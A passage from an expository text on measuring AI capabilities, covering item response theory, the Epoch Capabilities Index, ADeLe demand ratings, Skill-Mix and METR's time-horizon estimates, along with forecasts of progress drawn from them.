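The last column gives the number of items at which the expected gap is twice its standard error. On both kinds of item, the stronger model's odds of success (successes per failure) are about 2.7 times the weaker model's, but on the easy items both models fail so rarely that a short test can't detect the difference. Guessing can also make the difference harder to detect. If the difficult items were multiple choice with four options each, lucky guesses would raise the success rates to 53% and 72% and shrink the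 gap from 24 points to 18.

Only differences on this scale have meaning. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so whoever builds the scale has to choose a zero, as well as a unit.

### Joining benchmarks that share models

The same formula can link models that never took the same test. Suppose an older model took one benchmark, a newer model took another, and a third model took both. The example treats each benchmark as one large item and sets the easier one's difficulty to 0.

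| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Middle | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Newer | not tested | 73% | 5 |

The middle model scored 95% on the easy benchmark, which places it at 3. It scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which places that benchmark one unit higher, at 4. The newer model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, which places it another unit higher, at 5. We would expect the older model to score about 5% on the hard benchmark and the newer one 99% on the easy benchmark, though neither took those tests.

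The middle model's 95% is the weak point because it is on the flat part of the curve. If the score had been 97%, the middle model, the hard benchmark and the newer model would all have been half a unit higher. Many overlapping results are needed to keep such errors from building up along the chain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. For model m and benchmark b, the expected score is

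score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope, which has the role of discrimination. The fit chooses the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. It makes no assumption about release dates or training compute.

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no other published results. Splitting a benchmark in half would therefore roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, since so few models have done well on them.

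Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a value with a 90% range. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curves are steep enough to be informative. In the published parameters, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes, so scores on them rise at very different rates as ability increases.

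| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but models pass through its useful range sooner.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, a model at 166 should score about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Hong (2026) tried both on real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

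### What the index has been used to forecast

On the original scale, where GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend, Ho and colleagues projected a value of about 4.4 in October 2028, which would mean repeating the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 roughly three times. To test the method, they also fitted a line to the data available at the start of September 2024. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after that date. They chose the date as the hardest for the method, so a small error is a fairly good result.

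Within each of three families of Llama models, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and tenfold more compute added roughly 0.3 to 0.5 units. This is more useful to a developer than a trend over time, which can't predict what a particular training run will achieve. The developer could in principle extend a family's line to a larger model and convert the result into expected scores on many benchmarks at once, much as Ruan and colleagues did with their ability scores. But each family had only four models, and the slopes differed a good deal. Ho and colleagues used the slopes to estimate that better training methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold.

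The index may also help show whether progress is speeding up. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. When the simulated pace was constant, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend treating a detection only as a reason to investigate further. In the real data, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024.

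Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index in *Frontier Lag* to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. Across 12,668 papers, the median study tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. However, most papers don't report when they ran their tests. Among the 746 that do and that tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

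### Scales built from individual tasks

An index made from average scores can rank benchmarks by difficulty but not the tasks inside them. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put agents and individual tasks on the same scale in *FrontierCS 2*. For nearly all of their 48 tasks, they took the code behind a computer-science paper, deleted the paper's main contribution, and asked an agent to write a replacement that beats the original. An attempt passes only if it wins on every metric, such as speed or accuracy, in every test. The best of twelve agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks, and all twelve failed the same 16.

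Passes and failures alone don't show how far out of reach those 16 tasks are. Mang and colleagues therefore also fitted which metrics each attempt beat and how far its overall score was from that of the original code. An agent's ability is called its FrontierCS Capabilities Index. Each ten-point increase multiplies the odds of beating a metric by about 2.7, and zero is set at the ability of a model named Kimi K2.7. A task's difficulty is the ability at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty was about equal to the strongest agent's ability, so the benchmark can still separate better agents than those available now. Mang and colleagues don't rank individual tasks because each agent attempted each task only once, which leaves the difficulty of any single task too uncertain.

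They also kept the difficulties fixed and re-estimated each agent's ability under different budgets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked highest at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. An agent's estimated ability therefore depends on its budget, as a benchmark score does.

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected others' published results, added new runs on six benchmarks, and put everything into one format. The collection covers 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks and 745 agents, each a combination of a model and its supporting software. They fitted the one-parameter model to the task results and compared the resulting ability estimates with Epoch AI's index. For the 74 models on both scales, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was about the same for programming and mathematics separately.

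*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built its own index from a different set of benchmarks and found even closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI over 118 model versions. Both figures show that the general order of models doesn't depend much on who chose the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about close rivals, because models several years apart differ so much that almost any broad test will put them in the right order, which raises the correlation. Messier and the ECI also share some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

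How evaluators set up a test affects task difficulty more than ability. One of Messier's benchmarks has 1,000 legal tasks, each with a long list of checks. Only 0.17% of attempts passed every check, but the average attempt passed 29% of them. Krsteski and colleagues found that both ways of scoring rank the five agents in almost the same order, although nearly every task looks impossible when an attempt must pass every check.

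### Measuring with items the best models already solve

Writing harder items takes time, so researchers have also tried to get more information from the easy ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves an easy item reveals how it would do on a hard one. The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. They treated an item as saturated if the three best models from one half-year all solved it, then studied the models from the next half-year.

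For each newer model, the researchers kept only the transcripts (full records of the model's work) of saturated items it had solved. Every answer was right, so correctness gave no information about the model's ability. A language model compared these transcripts in pairs with those of older models whose abilities were already known, and the researchers estimated the newer model's ability from these comparisons. They checked the estimate against the ability they had measured on the harder items using item response theory.

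The comparisons predicted results on the harder items. Across 16 models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones had a mean squared error of 1.37, or a typical error of about 1.2 units. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, was not significantly better than the baseline. However, the baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average of their predecessors. A baseline that assumed the usual rate of improvement would have been a harder test.

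The gains were clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The errors also fell in science and mathematics, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers repeated the test for earlier periods in those two subjects, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases.

The method did worst on the first reasoning models in early 2025, underestimating their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. For an item of discrimination 1 that such a model actually solved half the time, it would have forecast a success rate between 5% and 11%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but it was still large, so the extra text confusing the judge was not the only cause. This weakness is awkward for safety teams because they most need a warning when a new kind of model appears.

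Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, and the companies with the strongest models often don't release that reasoning. Even with all reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline in coding for each of six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### Equal accuracy and unequal ability

Item response theory can rate two models differently even when they get the same number of questions right. Suppose a test has ten items with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One model solves seven of the first ten and three of the others, and a second model does the reverse. Both score 50%, but their best-fitting abilities are about 0.3 and −0.3.

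*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) uses this possibility to argue that every score rests on a theory of what ability is, a theory that evaluators seldom state. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory gives more weight to questions where success correlates with success on other questions, so a valuable skill that few other questions require may count for little.

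Accuracy and estimated ability can also lead to different conclusions when a model's results are compared across tests. In an experiment with seven small models, one model was as accurate at judging whether any word in a list belongs to a given category as it was at recognising sarcasm. Its estimated ability was higher on the category task because the items were harder. Jo and Wilson add that models make systematic errors as well as random ones. A model may consistently fail a question because of how it is worded, and most benchmarks include only one wording of each question.

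The choice of theory often makes little difference to the ranking. Accuracy and item response theory mostly agreed on the order of Jo and Wilson's seven models, though item response theory separated some that accuracy could not, using fewer questions. In the Messier data, letting discrimination vary between tasks gave almost the same order as the one-parameter model, with a rank correlation of 0.99. If all models answer the same items, the one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as accuracy, because its ability estimates then depend only on the number of correct answers.

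Jo and Wilson don't claim that any one theory is correct. They ask evaluators to say what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, to check whether their conclusions hold under another theory. They also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which a simple average is good enough. They answer that people reuse scores to make much broader claims about progress or safety, and that stating the assumptions needn't slow engineers down.

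### Uneven skills behind one number

A single ability score can't describe a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than their estimate of its overall capability implied, and that Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. An analysis they cite found a second dimension in much the same data, along which Claude models stood out as strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. Other researchers use factor models to test how many such dimensions there are. A later section discusses this question of validity.

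Progress has also been uneven. In Messier, the best results average 97% on function calling, where an agent has to choose and operate software tools, but 57% on office and professional work. These averages use the best agent for each task, so no single agent does as well.

Using one number for ability is defensible because it still predicts a great deal. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models, close to the share that a single weighted average accounted for in Ruan and colleagues' data.

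Epoch AI has also added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimate models' abilities using only results from that field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. These scores can show which model is better in a field, but not whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales all the indices to rise at the same overall pace.

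### A unit without an everyday meaning

An outsider can't tell from an ECI of 166 what a model can do. Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless and advises readers to compare models instead. Even those comparisons can shift a little, because each new batch of results changes the fit for every model, including those whose benchmark scores haven't changed. Developers can also raise a model's ECI by training it to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more.

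*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the index's abstract unit as a drawback accepted in exchange for breadth. Because the index isn't tied to any outside measure, it can combine benchmarks that have nothing in common except the models tested on them.

Epoch AI explains what an ECI value means in two ways. Its website converts the value into an expected score on each benchmark, which helps readers who know the benchmarks. Epoch AI also relates the index to time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR estimates time horizon from a logistic fit on human time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points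 corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This conversion relies on a past correlation, so it would fail if models improved on short exam questions without getting better at long tasks.

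## Tasks whose difficulty is set or described in advance

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on which other models are in the comparison. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding how hard each task is before any model attempts it. They can either rate existing tasks for the abilities they demand or generate tasks from a recipe with an adjustable setting, such as the number of steps.

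### Rating what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that rates test items on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, both of which can make the item harder without requiring more ability. The system separately records the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

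Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a description and three examples for every level. These are some of the examples for two of the scales:

| Level | Quantitative reasoning | Mind modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name the capital of Japan | Solve a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Count the eggs in a basket | Follow someone's gaze to find their keys |
| 2 | Take 20% off the price of a $50 shirt | Tell from a scrunched nose that someone dislikes a smell |
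| 3 | Work out when 100 bacteria that double every half-hour will reach 10,000 | Notice that someone who keeps checking their watch wants to leave |
| 4 | Find the volume of a rotated shape with calculus | Predict where Sally will look for her marble |
| 5+ | Design a drug trial that allows for many confounding variables | Lead a negotiation between parties who misjudge each other's aims |

In the marble question, a classic psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires reasoning about her false belief, so the question is at about level 4 for mind modelling. It involves no numbers, so it is at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B", "some B are C" and two similar statements might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling.

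Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same amount of difficulty on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) could solve an item at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. This unit is easy to understand, but the ratings come from the written descriptions rather than people's results, and some of the examples don't fit the rule. One level 2 example is taking 20% off $50, which surely more than one adult in ten can do.

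GPT-4o did the rating, because 16,108 items on 18 scales would have been far too many for people to rate. For each item and scale, it was given the level descriptions, reasoned step by step and output a whole number. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per scale, three to an item, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers' agreement with each other before the discussion was 0.83. Since all five worked on the project, other people might interpret the scales less consistently.

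### Reading a model's abilities from the ratings

The items came from 20 existing benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on them. They estimated each model's ability on each scale in four steps:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being studied.
2. Calculate the share of items the model solved at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to those shares.
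4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the 3,785 items that counted for this scale. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the share it solved at each level would be the same. Adding or removing other models wouldn't change its ability either.

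Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable, because the ratings stop at 5+ and the curve has to be extended past them. The researchers extended it by adding an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and giving it half the weight in the fit. A very high ability estimate therefore reflects this assumption as well as the model's answers. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, had already solved 84% of the items, so the collection can do little to distinguish between today's much stronger models, even though the scales have no upper limit.

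The levels can explain sharp differences between scores. The *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard part. Many of the hard problems were at level 4 in reasoning instead of level 3. This is close to the model's own ability, where its success rate falls fastest as the level rises. A much weaker or much stronger model might lose fewer than ten points between the two parts. On this view, a benchmark score can jump simply because a steadily improving model has reached the level of most of the items.

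It is less clear whether the abilities rise predictably with scale. They generally rose with the number of parameters in the two model families with several sizes, but the gain from the second-largest model to the largest was small. These curves describe nine models in total, and Zhou and colleagues didn't use them to forecast a larger model's ability.

### Predicting success on new items

For each of the 15 models, the researchers also trained a classifier that uses an item's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will solve it. They measured the classifier's quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved item gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

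| What the classifier knows about an item | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and the chance of guessing wrong | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text (using a fine-tuned Llama model) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A single difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only unusualness, length and the chance of guessing wrong | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

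The ratings predicted success as well as the full text did on familiar tasks and better on new benchmarks, where prediction is harder and more useful. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points. But the advantage over asking GPT-4o how difficult an item is shrank from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. Predictions on new benchmarks were also worse for reasoning models, with an AUROC of 0.71 for o1 compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

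These classifiers don't use the ability profile. To predict success from the profile alone, Zhou and colleagues applied the one-parameter model of item response theory to each scale, using the item's demand as its difficulty. With an ability of 4.3, a model has a 91% chance of meeting a demand of 2 and a 33% chance of meeting a demand of 5. The researchers then averaged the 18 results and the chance of guessing correctly, giving extra weight to low values because a model can fail an item if it lacks a single ability. The average AUROC was 0.76, and the predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. The profile is easy to read, but its predictions are rougher than the classifiers'.

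Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), not the share of predictions that were right.

### Whether the ratings match what models find hard

In the *Nature* version, success fell as demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales, counting for each scale only the items on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest. The exception was spatial reasoning, which few of the benchmarks test. On some individual items, the result clearly didn't match the rated demand. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered a question about how to serve a lawsuit on a university, although both it and the human raters had put the question at level 5 for knowledge of social science.

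Language models rate difficulty less dependably in studies of school and university exams, where students' results show how hard each question is. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found that ten models could put Brazilian exam questions in a roughly useful order of difficulty, but their estimates of absolute difficulty were biased. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the difficulty students experienced, and larger models were not reliably more accurate.

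*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested struggled to recognise hard items. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, while the older GPT-4.1 matched the real levels best. If raters find more items easy as they improve, rating the same items again with a newer model would lower their levels, so a supposedly absolute scale would depend on the version of the rater.

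These studies are only indirect evidence about ADeLe, because they look at difficulty for students and use a single overall level instead of detailed descriptions of separate abilities. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, agreement with people and predictive power hardly changed. But both models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show whether a much stronger rater would give similar results. An evaluator can reduce the risk by keeping one rater for all items, or by checking each new rater against the levels people agreed on.

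### Generating combinations of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) adjusts difficulty by changing the number of skills a model must combine. The evaluator starts with a list of N skills, repeatedly picks k of them at random, and asks the model for a text that shows all k. With k = 2, the model might have to write a few sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor and a valid deduction. Raising k makes the task harder without anyone having to write new questions.

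The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with k. A list of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five, and each set can go with many topics. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen most of the larger combinations in its training text. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did reasonably well at k = 5 and argued that it must be combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

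Random selection makes it harder to memorise answers, but developers can still train a model for this kind of test. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four and five, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning. They may have improved in a general ability, or partly in doing an unusual writing exercise, and a higher Skill-Mix score alone doesn't show which.

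An adjustable k could help forecasters, because they can choose a value at which small models sometimes succeed. But if a text counts only when it shows all k skills, gradual improvement in each skill can still look like a sudden jump in the score, as in the ten-step example earlier. Grading also requires judging whether each skill is present, which is harder to automate than checking a number.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

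*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) varies the length of a task while keeping each step easy. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, looks up the numbers for the words it is given, and adds them to a running total. Because the model has the plan and all the facts it needs, a failure must come from carrying out the steps badly.

If errors are independent, the p^n rule from the ten-step example gives the number of steps n at which a model with success rate p per step completes half its tasks:

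n = log(0.5) / log(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. On a one-step test, the improvement is less than one percentage point, and a reader might conclude that progress has nearly stopped, even though the length of task the model can complete has grown tenfold. Task length also has no maximum, so an evaluator can keep extending the test as models improve.

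In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context. Larger models completed many more steps than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. Size alone didn't stop earlier errors from causing new ones, but reasoning before answering reduced this problem. A forecast based on one-step accuracy would therefore be too optimistic for long tasks, so evaluators need to measure success at several lengths.

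Zhou and colleagues regard added length as a distraction when measuring reasoning. An exercise that requires ten correct simple additions is harder than a single addition but takes no more quantitative reasoning, so they think it makes models look less able than they are. The long-horizon study, however, measures whether models stay accurate through many easy steps. Evaluators should therefore discount the effect of length when they want to know whether a model understands arithmetic, but not when they want it to process a thousand invoices.

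### From artificial tasks to natural ones

Real work could be either harder or easier than keeping a running total. *PACE* (2026) notes that agents have to use tools and recover from their own errors. They also aren't given a complete plan, which makes the work harder. But a programming agent can run its code, notice a mistake and fix it, so one error needn't ruin the result.

*PACE* gives some reason to expect that simple tests might predict an agent's results. It argues that fixing software issues requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which cheaper tests also measure. But its argument is about items carefully selected from existing benchmarks for this purpose, so it lends little support to using word lists and sums.

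There is better evidence that ADeLe carries over to new tasks, because its predictions held up fairly well on benchmarks the classifiers had never seen. But those benchmarks were mostly exam-like. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, and included few that resemble an agent's work. Their results therefore show that the ratings carry over from one set of questions to another, but leave open whether they carry over to a job.

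Generated tasks also lack a common unit of difficulty, so nobody can say whether combining five skills is harder than adding fifty numbers. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues decided against using such tasks to calibrate their scales. Their scale for length does have a unit that applies to both artificial and natural tasks, because it is based on the time a competent person would need.

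## Human working time as the unit of difficulty

METR, the group that asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes, measures the difficulty of whole tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. Its main result for each model is a 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. An outsider can picture what this means, unlike a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

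### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Choose tasks. METR's are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
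3. Run the agent on each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours rather than two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took when checking the task.

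*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* writes the curve for one model as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of human time lowers it by β. This is item response theory with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The chance of success is 50% where the right side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

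t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the log odds of success are 1.2 and the chance is 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance falls to 23%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below 120 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

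Real models show a similar gap. METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to a web forum post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.56.

METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability. In the example, the fitted curve would put it at about 36 seconds. Measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

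### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent can also run all day without having a day-long horizon, if the work is easy or the agent never succeeds. Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, that people are "reading too much into the graph" in many ways.

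A task also counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, processing a thousand invoices is a short task, even though a model may lose accuracy as it works through them. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers another problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

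The 50% success rate is ambiguous too. It could mean that the model always solves half of the two-hour tasks, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails a particular two-hour task, a second attempt is therefore less likely to succeed than the 50% rate suggests.

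### How the doubling time has changed

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper reports that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Over the previous six years, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

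Exponential growth makes forecasts of dates fairly tolerant of measurement error. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the error would be 3.3 doublings, and correcting this would delay a forecast by about two years at seven months per doubling. The growth rate matters more. METR noted that fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 would bring forward the date when AI can do month-long tasks by about 2.5 years, and that this recent trend might be the better guide.

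METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Doubling times since 2023 became shorter:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
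| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes because version 1.1 reuses the old measurements of the earliest models. In the other rows, the trend became steeper because older models' estimates fell while newer models' rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The models hadn't changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which produces a slightly different trend.

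METR also changed the software that runs the agents. This had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks with the new software.

By then the suite was becoming too easy for the best models. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans nearly 16 months of progress. Locating the point where success falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

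In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

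The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

These results can be used to check the older trends. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the six-year trend of doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by November 2026, which underestimates progress about fivefold. The shorter, more recent trend of doubling every four months gives 32 hours, much closer to a working week. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between.

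People inside METR also expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours for the kinds of task in METR's suite, but doubted that her colleagues could build tasks to measure a horizon that long.

METR also included tasks that call for judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

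Models made some progress on the first of these tasks. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had placed every model "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still found no design worth using, so a borderline rating evidently doesn't mean a design is usable.

METR has too few judgement tasks to say how fast models are improving at them. These tasks are also hard to include in the logistic fit, which requires a yes or no for each run, because experts scoring a research proposal may disagree about whether it succeeded. The working-week figure therefore describes tasks with a checkable result, and it would be a mistake to apply it to choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, told *MIT Technology Review* that much more work is needed.

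### A trend over release dates

The time-horizon trend, like the release-date forecast for SWE-bench Verified, predicts what the best model will be able to do from the date rather than from compute. It averages over everything developers changed along the way, so it can't be used to predict the result of a particular training run or whether one source of progress is about to run out.

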